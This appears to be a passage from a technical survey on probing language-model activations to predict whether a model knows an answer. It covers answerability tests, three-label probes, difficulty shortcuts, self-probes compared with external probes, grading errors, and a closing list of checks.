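1. Write templates that suit all three groups, such as "In what year was this person born?", and use each template equally often in every group.
2. Fill them with well-documented subjects, obscure but documented ones, and ones for which no answer exists.
3. Ask the model each answerable question many times, and sort the questions into known and unknown by its answers.
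4. Train a text-only classifier for each of the two tests, and rewrite or drop questions until it scores close to 0.5.

Some researchers match questions even more closely by editing one question into two versions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) trained its probes on 2,000 pairs of maths problems from SUM. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) compared clear and ambiguous versions of the same medical questions and found that the two kinds produced well-separated clusters of activations in several layers of Qwen2.5 7B.

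Pairs like these keep the subject fixed, but the edit usually changes both targets. A model that solves the school problem about four pupils can't solve it without Adam's score, so a detector of either target would separate the two versions. The answerability test should use only pairs whose answerable version the model gets wrong.

A test can pair obscure real people or events with invented ones. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 non-existent terms and entities. To make an entity, they joined a common pattern such as "Methods in" to a rarer phrase such as "Intelligent Human". For terms, they also blended words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule chemistry". They then searched a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded every candidate that appeared in it.

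The search is a good filter, but it can't prove that an entity is invented, since a real event described in other words would pass it. The wording of the invented entities may also give them away. Two people rated them just as plausible as rare real ones but significantly less specific, and some of the published examples, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", have a strange word order that a probe could easily learn to recognise. The invented terms did not differ significantly from real ones in plausibility or specificity, so they are probably the better choice.

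Jung and Gonen conclude that models respond to invented concepts much as they do to rare real ones. If so, pairing questions about the two makes a demanding answerability test, because a probe can't succeed by detecting how the model is about to respond. But the result would apply mainly to questions that are unanswerable because they assume something false, as a question about when an invented festival began assumes that the festival existed.

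**Facts recorded after training.** A model trained on data up to 2025 can't know who won the 2026 men's football World Cup, although anybody can now look it up. It also can't know how many spectators sneezed during the final, which nobody counted. The model could still have learned that winners get recorded and sneezes don't, so a probe might separate these questions by detecting something close to answerability. But the questions also differ in wording, and the probe might be detecting that instead.

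Using the same template for both questions in a pair creates another problem. Suppose two village fairs took place after the model's training data ended, and only one recorded its attendance. The model cannot tell which one from anything it learned in training. A probe that scores well above 0.5 on many such pairs must be using some clue in the names or dates, so these pairs are more useful for checking the test set than for testing the probe.

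Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. For each question, they took one greedy answer and five sampled answers from each model, and labelled the question "unknown" for that model if none of the six was correct. The models agreed only moderately on which questions were unknown, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A researcher therefore can't reuse one model's labels for another.

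Six answers are also too few to show that a model can't supply an answer. Sadeghi and Becker calculate that if a model gives an answer 5% of the time, five samples have a 77% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 59 samples.

Sadeghi and Becker's models mostly declined to answer, so refusals made up 68 to 92% of the "unknown" class. A direction trained on these labels mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly, and may carry little information about confident errors. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown", refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors the model had rarely repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors it had repeated at least 80% of the time. A knowledge test should report results separately for refusals, rarely repeated errors and often repeated errors, since a probe may pass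 on the first two and fail on the last.

### Training with three labels

With two labels, the unknown questions have to share a class with either the known or the unanswerable ones. A researcher can avoid this by training a probe on three labels. The usual method is a version of logistic regression with one weight vector per class:

$$\Pr(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top h + b_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_j^\top h + b_j}}, \qquad c, j \in \{\text{known}, \text{unknown}, \text{unanswerable}\}$$

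The probe uses the direction $w_{\text{known}} - w_{\text{unknown}}$ for the knowledge test and $w_{\text{unknown}} - w_{\text{unanswerable}}$ for the answerability test.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of such a probe. In the invented dataset, an answerability detector that labels every answerable question "known" classifies 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly. So does a knowledge detector that labels every question the model doesn't know "unanswerable". Both misclassify all 200 unknown questions, but readers can see this only if the researcher reports results for each class.

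*Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates* (2026) trained a three-way classifier for "known knowns", "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" that was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This doesn't test whether a probe separates answerability from model knowledge, because the classifier's input was how much a model's responses varied between paraphrases, and the "unknown unknowns" were questions that combined material from different subjects.

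### Why the angle between two probes is weak evidence

Researchers sometimes train one probe for each target and measure the angle between the two directions. A large angle does not by itself show that the model represents the targets separately, because two probes for the same target can also have a large angle between them.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions that all came from the same labels and activations. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma$ describes how much activations vary within a class, their directions have the form

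$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means, while a smaller one puts less weight on coordinates that vary a lot within each class. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes used a moderate $\lambda$ and had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

Such directions can be far apart even when both are attempts to detect the same thing. Suppose, in two dimensions, that $\Delta\mu = (3, 1)$ and the variance within each class is 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. With $\lambda = 0$, the direction is $(0.03, 1)$, about 70 degrees from the difference of means. Rescaling the coordinates also changes angles, as in the earlier example where whitening turned an angle of 11 degrees into a right angle.

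Noise also increases the angle between two probes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If two probes are the same true direction, each with its own random error of equal length added, the angle between them is about 60 degrees. A researcher can measure this effect by training two probes for one target on separate halves of the data.

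A small angle can be just as misleading. Let $a$ be the average activation for known questions minus the average for unknown ones, and let $b$ be the average for unknown questions minus the average for unanswerable ones. With the usual two-class labels, the differences of means are

$$w_{\text{answerability}} = \frac{k}{k+m}\,a + b, \qquad w_{\text{knowability}} = a + \frac{u}{u+m}\,b$$

In the invented dataset, the two directions are $0.6a + b$ and $a + 0.71b$. Even if $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, the directions are only about 23.5 degrees apart, because both depend on the difference between known and unanswerable questions. If $m$ is 0, they are identical. The two tests avoid these problems because they measure what a probe's scores separate, regardless of its direction.

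### Using a larger model to mark what is knowable

A model has epistemic uncertainty when it doesn't know Yokozuna's birth year, and aleatoric uncertainty when it could name any of several Dickens novels. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate the two in ordinary text. The word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly fixed, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations would be fine.

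They had no way to find the true probabilities of the next token, so they used a larger model as a stand-in:

1. Run a small model over text and keep the tokens on which it is uncertain, for example those where the entropy of its prediction is between 2 and 3 bits.
2. Run a larger model over the same text.
3. If the larger model's entropy is close to zero, label the small model's uncertainty "epistemic". If it is in the same 2-to-3-bit band, label it "aleatoric".
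4. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the small model's activations.

The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so without the narrow band a probe could do well just by estimating the small model's entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the preceding token across the classes, and for the LLaMA models they used only Wikipedia articles created after the training data cutoff. The table gives AUROCs for probes trained on Wikipedia text.

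| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | Stack Exchange | Small model's own entropy, on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The transfer from encyclopedia articles to code is impressive, since the two share little vocabulary. But the task was easier than it would be in practice, because step 3 leaves out every token that falls between the two classes. Including those tokens lowered accuracy from 85% to roughly 75% for LLaMA 7B and 65B.

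The larger model is an imperfect substitute for the truth. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, the "aleatoric" class also includes facts that neither model knows. Suppose the larger model knows 120 of the 200 unknown answers in the invented dataset. The other 80 would get the same label as the 500 unanswerable questions, and even a perfect answerability detector would score only 0.93.

The opposite error occurs when the larger model has memorised a passage. It will then be confident about a word that could have been almost anything, and the label will indicate that the small model lacked knowledge. The label also doesn't depend on whether the larger model is right. If it confidently gave the wrong birth year for Yokozuna, his birth year would still count as knowable.

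A better stand-in would reduce some of these errors, but having many possible continuations still isn't the same as having no answer. A request to name any Dickens novel has many right answers, and a model may predictably answer the Mars question with "Nobody knows". The probe's success is therefore evidence that activations distinguish a missing fact from a free choice of words, but it doesn't show how the probe would do on the answerability test.

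Ahdritz and colleagues also tried to make labels without a larger model. They turned Wikidata entries into prompts with one right answer, such as the country Stockholm is in, then reversed them into prompts with at least five right answers, such as a place in Sweden. They abandoned the attempt because the prompts weren't varied enough and the models didn't respond as expected.

Their other method needs no training. They showed the small model a prompt completed with one of its own guesses, then the same prompt again, and measured whether it copied the guess. They expected more copying when the model lacked a fact. This separated the classes at 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but barely beat chance for Pythia. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) uses a similar idea for whole answers. A model shown a made-up answer tends to repeat it when the question is factual and the model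 can't answer it, but can still produce a new answer when the question is open-ended.

### Ambiguous questions and induced ignorance

Measures of a model's uncertainty don't separate the two kinds of question well on their own. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing measures work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often pick one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer it confidently, so these questions got lower uncertainty scores than wrongly answered ones. If the question about Benedict counts as unanswerable because it omits the state, a measure of certainty would tend to rank it as more answerable than the question about Yokozuna.

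In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) compared probes trained on the two kinds of uncertainty more directly. They wanted to predict a model's errors on hard questions using only easy training questions. The model answers nearly all the easy questions correctly, so they created failures by damaging a copy of it in one of two ways. Dropout randomly removes part of the signal inside the attention layers, while unlearning trains the copy to do worse on questions it used to answer. They trained a probe to predict the damaged copy's successes and failures, then applied it to the original model.

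For comparison, they trained another probe on 1,000 AmbigQA questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. They tested all the probes with three models on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of hard multiple-choice science questions. Every test question had an answer, so this was a form of the knowledge test.

Hager and colleagues mainly used the Brier score and counted how often each method beat an ordinary probe trained on the undamaged model. Averaging their AUROCs over the three models and two test sets gives a different result.

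| What the probe learned from | Settings with a better Brier score | Mean AUROC, before the answer | Mean AUROC, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | (baseline) | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 11 of 12 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Unlearning | 10 of 12 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Ambiguous questions | 8 of 12 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

They conclude that ambiguity and a lack of confidence are too different for a probe to generalise from one to the other. The low AUROCs of the ambiguity probes fit this conclusion. But before the answer, the probes trained on induced ignorance did no better, and no method worked well enough for the comparison to mean much. A difference appears only after the answer, where a probe may be classifying the answer instead of the model's knowledge.

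The Brier scores mostly reflect how high or low a probe's predictions are overall. A probe trained on easy questions predicts high success rates, so almost anything that lowers its predictions will improve its score on hard questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 24.7% of the GPQA questions correctly. Always predicting 24.7% would give a Brier score of 0.186, better than any of the probes achieved, but an AUROC of 0.5. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would produce about the same success rate, and no probe could predict lucky guesses before the model made them.

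### Few direct tests

Wagner's evaluation of his retrained answerability probe comes closest to a full test. The probe did very well on what is effectively the answerability test and much worse on the knowledge test, as expected of an answerability detector. But his questions came from SelfAware, where words alone predict much of the label. The projections in the blog post are a rough version of the knowledge test, with refusals as a proxy for ignorance.

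No published study seems to have run both tests on a probe trained on correctness labels, or to have run both with matched wording on any probe. The experiment would not be large. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues already have a direction for predicting a model's success and thousands of birth-year questions, many of which the model gets wrong. Adding questions about a few hundred people like Chaucer, matched by period and region, would be enough for the answerability test.

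## Testing whether a knowledge probe reads the model or only the question

Suppose a probe measured only how famous a person is. On birth years, it would score Darwin above Yokozuna, and it would pass the knowledge test because models are more likely to have learned the birth years of famous people. But it would give Yokozuna the same score for every model, including one that had learned from wrestling magazines that he was born in 1966.

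Such a probe detects difficulty, meaning how likely models in general are to answer a question correctly. This is different from both answerability and one model's knowledge. A difficulty probe can still warn users about likely wrong answers, but it is not evidence that a model's activations carry information about what that particular model knows.

### Two models trained on different data

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measured more than question difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. A had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and B on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA, then looked at the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

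| Classifier | Average P(IK) where only A was right | Average P(IK) where only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each classifier gave a higher average score to the questions its own model got right. If both classifiers measured only difficulty, they would have given the higher average to the same set of questions. The differences are small, at 0.055 and 0.068, and the two sets of scores overlap heavily.

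The differences could also come from the labels. If A is better at geography and B at sport, a classifier trained on A's record can learn to score geography questions higher just by recognising the subject. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained two more classifiers, each starting from one model but using the other's labels. The table gives AUROCs for all four.

| Labels from | Starting from A | Starting from B |
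|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Model B | 0.846 | 0.872 |

If a model's activations held special information about its own success, they should predict its labels better than the other model's activations do. This was true for B's labels, but the two models' activations tied on A's. One explanation is that B's activations are better by about 0.013 at predicting either model's labels, and that each model's activations have an advantage of about 0.013 on its own labels. The two effects would cancel for A's labels and add up to 0.026 for B's. Without confidence intervals, though, it is hard to distinguish 0.013 from zero.

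Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a similar comparison on larger models and reached a more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, their own success and each other's on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Whose success | AUROC, Qwen predicting | AUROC, Llama predicting |
|---|---|---|
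| Qwen's | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama predicted its own. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in several other pairs of models, and they conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

Differences between the predictors may also be hiding a small advantage in the paper's figures. If we separate the two effects as before, Qwen and Llama have an average advantage of about 0.013 on their own labels. For two pairs of smaller models in the appendix, the average advantages are 0.009 and 0.005. All three are positive, but each could easily be chance because the test set had only about 3,500 questions.

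Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3 8B, on the records of eight models. Given only the question and the model's name, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model's record. Records from other models helped because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

### How agreement between models hides an advantage

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this shared difficulty makes ordinary test sets unsuitable for the comparison. They studied three models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for example, they trained a "self-probe" on Llama's activations and "external probes" on the activations of Qwen and Gemma reading the same question. They trained all of these probes with labels that recorded whether Llama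 answered correctly. They trained another external probe on an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers and doesn't answer questions.

The main probes were logistic regressions on the last token of the question, at every fifth layer. The main results average the AUROC over those layers. Three of the five datasets test factual knowledge (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The models got no supporting documents.

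On the full test sets, the self-probes had no clear advantage over external probes. External probes matched them for all three models in mathematics, and for Llama and Qwen on facts. Gemma's self-probe did better than external probes on facts, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models, so its advantage may only mean that its activations represent questions better.

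The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. To see why this matters, suppose that Llama and Qwen each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, with both right on 400, both wrong on 400, and each right alone on 100. The table shows how well three perfect detectors would predict Llama's success.

| What the probe detects | AUROC on all 1,000 questions | AUROC on the 200 where they disagree |
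|---|---|---|
| Whether Llama will be right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How many of the two models will be right | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Whether Qwen will be right | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A probe that measures only shared difficulty scores 0.98 on the full set, so a self-probe can hardly do better. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested each pair of models on its disagreement subset, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The TriviaQA subsets contain about 1,600 to 2,300 of the 10,000 questions.

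They trained every probe on the full training set and used the disagreement subsets only to select which test predictions to score. Within a disagreement subset, Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, so a probe trained there on Qwen's activations to predict Llama's correctness could detect whether Qwen would succeed and reverse the prediction. This would bring back the problem the subset is meant to remove.

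On the disagreement subsets, self-probes had a statistically significant advantage for all three models on all three factual datasets, but none in mathematics. Small neural networks gave the same pattern as the linear probes.

### What a 5% advantage means

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This percentage is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

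$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}} \times 100$$

If the best external probe scores 0.50, an advantage of 5% means the self-probe scores 0.525. In a second round of tests, which added Qwen3 32B as a stronger external source, the raw differences for the three original models on facts were 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine were no longer significant.

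The self-probes also did poorly in absolute terms. On TriviaQA, Gemma's raw advantage of 0.034 was 6.8% of the gap between the external probe's score and a perfect score, which implies about 0.50 for the external probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation gives self-probe scores of roughly 0.50 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen. These numbers are lowered by averaging over layers, because the advantage is near zero in early layers and starts to grow around layers 10 to 15. Even at the best layers, the scores are only about 0.53 to 0.59. The advantage therefore seems real on factual questions, but these probes are poor at predicting which of two disagreeing models will be right.

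It is also unclear which model's activations explain the self-probe's advantage. Suppose that only Gemma's activations contain information about the model's own success. A probe that predicts Llama's success from Gemma's activations would learn to use this information, because Gemma's success matches Llama's on 80% of questions. On the disagreement subset, the information would give the wrong prediction every time. Llama's self-probe would then outperform this probe there, even though Llama's activations contained no information about Llama's own success.

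A gap therefore shows that at least one model in the pair has information about its own success. Ashuach and colleagues found a gap for every pair on every factual dataset, so at most one of the three models could lack this information. A more direct test would compare a probe on the external model's activations with a probe on both models' combined activations, using all the questions.

Ashuach and colleagues discuss another possible explanation. Many of the questions on which models disagree are borderline, and self-probes might handle borderline questions better. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the performance of external probes fell more. This reply doesn't rule out that explanation, because the subset consists of questions on which the external model's own success predicts the wrong outcome. External probes could do worse for that reason,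 whether or not borderline questions also favour self-probes.

Grading errors are also a problem because they are more common in the disagreement subset, since a single error can turn an agreement into a disagreement. A factual answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer, so "Tirana" would pass when the right answer was "Iran". If 2% of each model's labels were wrong at random and two models appeared to disagree on 20% of questions, about a sixth of those disagreements would be false. Errors like these would probably make a real advantage look smaller.

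For mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure determines how hard it is, and that any model's activations can reflect this structure. Another possible reason is that success depends on what the model works out after the probe has read the activation, as it may have in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments with longer reasoning. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens on a mathematical problem, but only 32 on a factual question. The GSM1K subsets are also small, with 142 to 216 questions.

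Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns and gave the model the list in a sentence beginning "This text discusses". They trained probes on the resulting activations to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54 to 75% of the original probes' margin over chance. Much of what a knowledge probe detects therefore seems to be how familiar the model is with the things a question mentions, rather than whether it knows the particular fact. This is consistent with the features Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names.

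### Recalling the wrong city

Familiarity can mislead a probe even if it is specific to one model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model wrongly completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago, which gives the right answer when the sentence is about where he studied. By contrast, a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" is probably not recalling anything about her.

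To separate these two kinds of error, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later tokens in each prompt, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

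Detection methods based on the model's internal states separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly detect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

Part of this similarity follows from the definition of associated errors, which selects errors that depend on the name as much as correct answers do. The paper acknowledges this for its attention results. But associated errors also behaved like correct answers when the activations of the name and of the last token were disturbed directly, a test that wasn't used to sort the errors.

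An overall AUROC would hide the problem because only 16% of Llama's errors were associated. A probe that scored 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would still have an overall AUROC of $0.84 \times 0.90 + 0.16 \times 0.60$, or 0.85.

The mix of correct answers and errors also varies with the subject's fame. Cheang and colleagues measured fame by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page and divided the subjects into three groups. For the least viewed group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. For the most viewed group, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors. A probe that measured only fame would therefore separate many unassociated errors from correct answers but would tend to miss associated errors.

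### Shortcuts in the question

A small model can be enough to test for difficulty. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier on question embeddings from sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' assessor, the classifier predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

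Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts that let a classifier predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. The classifier can recognise subjects in which the model is weak, or questions with only two options, which are easier to guess. Some datasets also list only one of several right answers. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, although he worked in both. A probe can then learn to predict failure for that kind of question, whatever the model knows.

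They also changed four of the datasets to reduce these shortcuts by removing questions with two options, testing on subjects that didn't appear in training, or both. They then compared the sBERT classifier with a probe of Llama's activations, here a small neural network. The margins in the table are the differences between the two AUROCs.

| Dataset and change | sBERT, before and after | Probe, before and after | Margin, before and after |
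|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.83, 0.58 | 0.89, 0.70 | 0.06, 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.81, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 |
| Mintaka, both changes | 0.67, 0.62 | 0.77, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.11 |
| Explain (long answers), new subjects | 0.69, 0.62 | 0.85, 0.69 | 0.15, 0.07 |

The probe's score fell on every dataset, so some of its original success came from shortcuts. On ParaRel, the probe originally scored 0.89, but sBERT scored 0.83 without any access to Llama.

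Seo and colleagues interpret the margin as the part of the probe's success that comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This probably overstates the model's awareness. sBERT, a 22.7-million-parameter encoder, contains little information about who is famous, so it can't use fame as well as Llama's activations can, and the margin includes the effect of fame. AUROCs also don't add up in this way, because two sources of information may overlap. The sBERT score is better understood as a lower bound on what the question alone reveals.

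One comparison supports the idea that the probe relied too heavily on the question. The researchers told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens to compute a single measure of confidence, which carries far less information about the question than the thousands of activations the probe uses. This measure did much worse than the probe on the original ParaRel (0.69 against 0.89) but slightly better on new subjects (0.73 against 0.70). The same reversal occurred on the changed versions of HotpotQA and Mintaka, but not on Explain.

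### Difficulty baselines and careless graders

Some measures of difficulty don't need an encoder. In an experiment separate from their yes/no logic task, Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. They tried to predict success from four features of the problem, including the number of premises, proof depth and prompt length. On new kinds of problem, this baseline beat every probe that used activations from before the answer.

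The same experiment shows how grading can create a signal. Villuri and colleagues first graded the conclusions by whether they shared keywords with the reference. A longer or more complete answer is more likely to contain the right keywords, even if its logic is wrong. So a probe can predict the label by detecting only what kind of answer the model is about to write, such as a long one. The probe will also transfer to new problems if the grading has the same flaw there.

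One study compared probes with a baseline that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format. With keyword grading, the probe scored 0.86 on new problems and the baseline 0.87. Two strong language models then graded the answers again. Under strict grading, the share of correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and for a 4-billion-parameter model the baseline scored 0.95 and the probe 0.82. The models being tested often wrote fragments or half a conclusion, so many of the failures were obvious at a glance.

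Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found an error in his own earlier labels. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of a model's answers to school maths problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that his program could read were correct. In many of the earlier "failures", the model had reached the limit before finishing its answer. A probe trained on those labels could do well by predicting which problems need long solutions.

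### Two answers to the same question

A baseline can include only the kinds of difficulty that someone thought to measure. Kirin avoided this by comparing a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question, so difficulty was the same for both.

One study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The model answered synthetic logic questions by reasoning in writing, and four answers were sampled for each question. A linear probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

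On a first set of 599 questions, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. On a second set of 1,164 questions, with features such as proof depth and prompt length added to the baseline, the probe and the baseline were almost level, at 0.683 and 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

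The same set included 73 pairs of test answers, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the pairs, with a 95% interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline did so in 52%. Question difficulty can't explain this result, but other factors can.

A text classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%. The probe chose correctly in 76% of pairs where the model would state the wrong answer earlier than the right one, but in only 52% of the other pairs. Kirin suggests that the model may have been moving quickly towards a wrong answer, which may already have shown in its first words. The probe's accuracy was 53% on school maths problems and 57% for a second version of the model, and both intervals include 50%. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kirin ran the timing analysis after seeing the main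 result.

The method works only with activations from after the model has begun to write. At the last token of the prompt, the activation is the same for every sampled answer, so a probe there would give both answers in a pair the same score. For such probes, the nearest equivalent is to keep the question fixed and vary the model, as the disagreement subset does.

The other limit is that Kirin's test doesn't measure how well a probe predicts model knowledge. Model knowledge is a success rate for the whole question, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and a probe that predicted it perfectly would score exactly 50%. A higher score means that the probe detects whether a particular attempt is going well, which is useful but isn't knowledge in this sense.

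### Checks in order

These checks apply to probes that predict success on answerable questions. Each supports a stronger or more specific claim than AUROC alone. The checks start with the labels because a grading error can affect every later result.

1. Grade a few hundred answers by hand, look for right answers missing from the reference list, and make sure the length limit isn't cutting answers short. If the labels hold up, the researcher can claim that the probe predicts whether this model answers correctly on this kind of question.

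2. Compare the probe with the best available measures of difficulty, including the question's subject, form and length, the fame of the people or things it mentions, and a good text encoder. Test on subjects that didn't appear in training. If adding the activations to these measures improves the prediction, the claim can be that the activations carry information about success that the measures miss. That information may still be about difficulty.

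3. Train external probes on several other models, including at least one stronger model, using the target model's labels. If the self-probe does no better on the full test set, the researcher can claim only that activations of this general kind predict success. A self-probe that does better supports a claim about the particular model, provided that its activations aren't simply better at predicting every model.

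4. Test each pair of models on its disagreement subset, in both directions and without retraining. A consistent advantage for self-probes supports the claim that some models' activations carry information about their own success that other models' activations lack. To attribute it to one model, show that adding that model's activations to an external probe improves predictions on the full test set.

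5. Report results separately for errors in which the model recalls something false, using Cheang and colleagues' intervention or repeated sampling to find them. A probe that flags these errors as well as the others supports the claim that it detects missing knowledge. If it flags only the others, the claim should be that it detects whether the model recalls anything relevant.

6. If the probe reads part of the answer, compare right and wrong answers to the same question, and give a text classifier the same words. Beating 50% supports the claim that the probe distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. To claim that the activations add something to the visible text, the probe also has to beat the text classifier.
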